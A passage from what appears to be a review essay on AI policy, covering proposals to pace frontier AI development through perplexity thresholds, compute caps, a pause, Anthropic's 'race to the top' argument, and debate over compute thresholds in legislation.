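| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He emphasises that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity value. This unpredictability is a reason for caution near a new level, but it also means that regulators cannot tell from perplexity which dangers to guard against.

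He acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above zero, and nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3.

More seriously, perplexity reflects only pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore encourage companies to work more on reasoning and other later stages of training, much as the limit on link speed led Nvidia and DeepSeek to work around slow links. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those stages. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure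 among several, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. He quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research over thresholds that depend on safety cases. Compute is easier to count, and a cap doesn't require agreement on whether a model is safe enough. ChinaTalk argues that a cap would reduce the United States' lead by less than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, halving it sets a company back by log 2 / log 15 of a year, or about three months. The delay would be longer if researchers then had too little compute for their experiments.

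Lifland also has a more basic disagreement with Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. His plan depends on how China would respond to an American pause, and none of the attempts so far provides evidence on that.

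### Racing to the top

Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. But he says they have changed how other companies behave, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

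The embedded evaluators look like a case of this. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman promised the same access on the day Anthropic committed to it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed later in September called for similar steps, and METR began its independent assessment of Anthropic after an agreement in October. But Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace frontier AI development, so it may have been about to do something similar anyway.

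Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, drawing other companies towards better practices but also towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. Amodei admits that a company can lead a race to the top from second place, though with less force, so Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to be in front. He also thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing, that careful work can make the risks small. He finds the recruitment example flawed too, because candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

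Mowshowitz agrees with much of the legislation. Like Amodei, he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. He would let federal law override state law on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas, but he is more flexible about issues like deepfakes and content labels.

Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop them, as it dropped its earlier pledge. Legislation would make them harder to abandon, but critics suspect the motives behind it. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an opinion piece, reports David Sacks's claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The article puts current frontier models at about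 10²⁷, 100 times as many. Sacks argues that such a low threshold would burden start-ups that only adapt an open-weight model, and would protect Anthropic from competition.

If Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, it is hard to reconcile with an essay whose rules, by Parekh's account, apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But there is a reason besides self-interest to favor a low threshold. If the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, it passed 10²⁵ operations almost three years ago. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since, a developer can now achieve with 10²⁵ operations what would then have taken more than 20 times as many. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more capable models every year, along with more small companies. Lawmakers could limit the burden on start-ups by exempting those that only fine-tune someone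 else's model, unless their changes make it significantly more capable.
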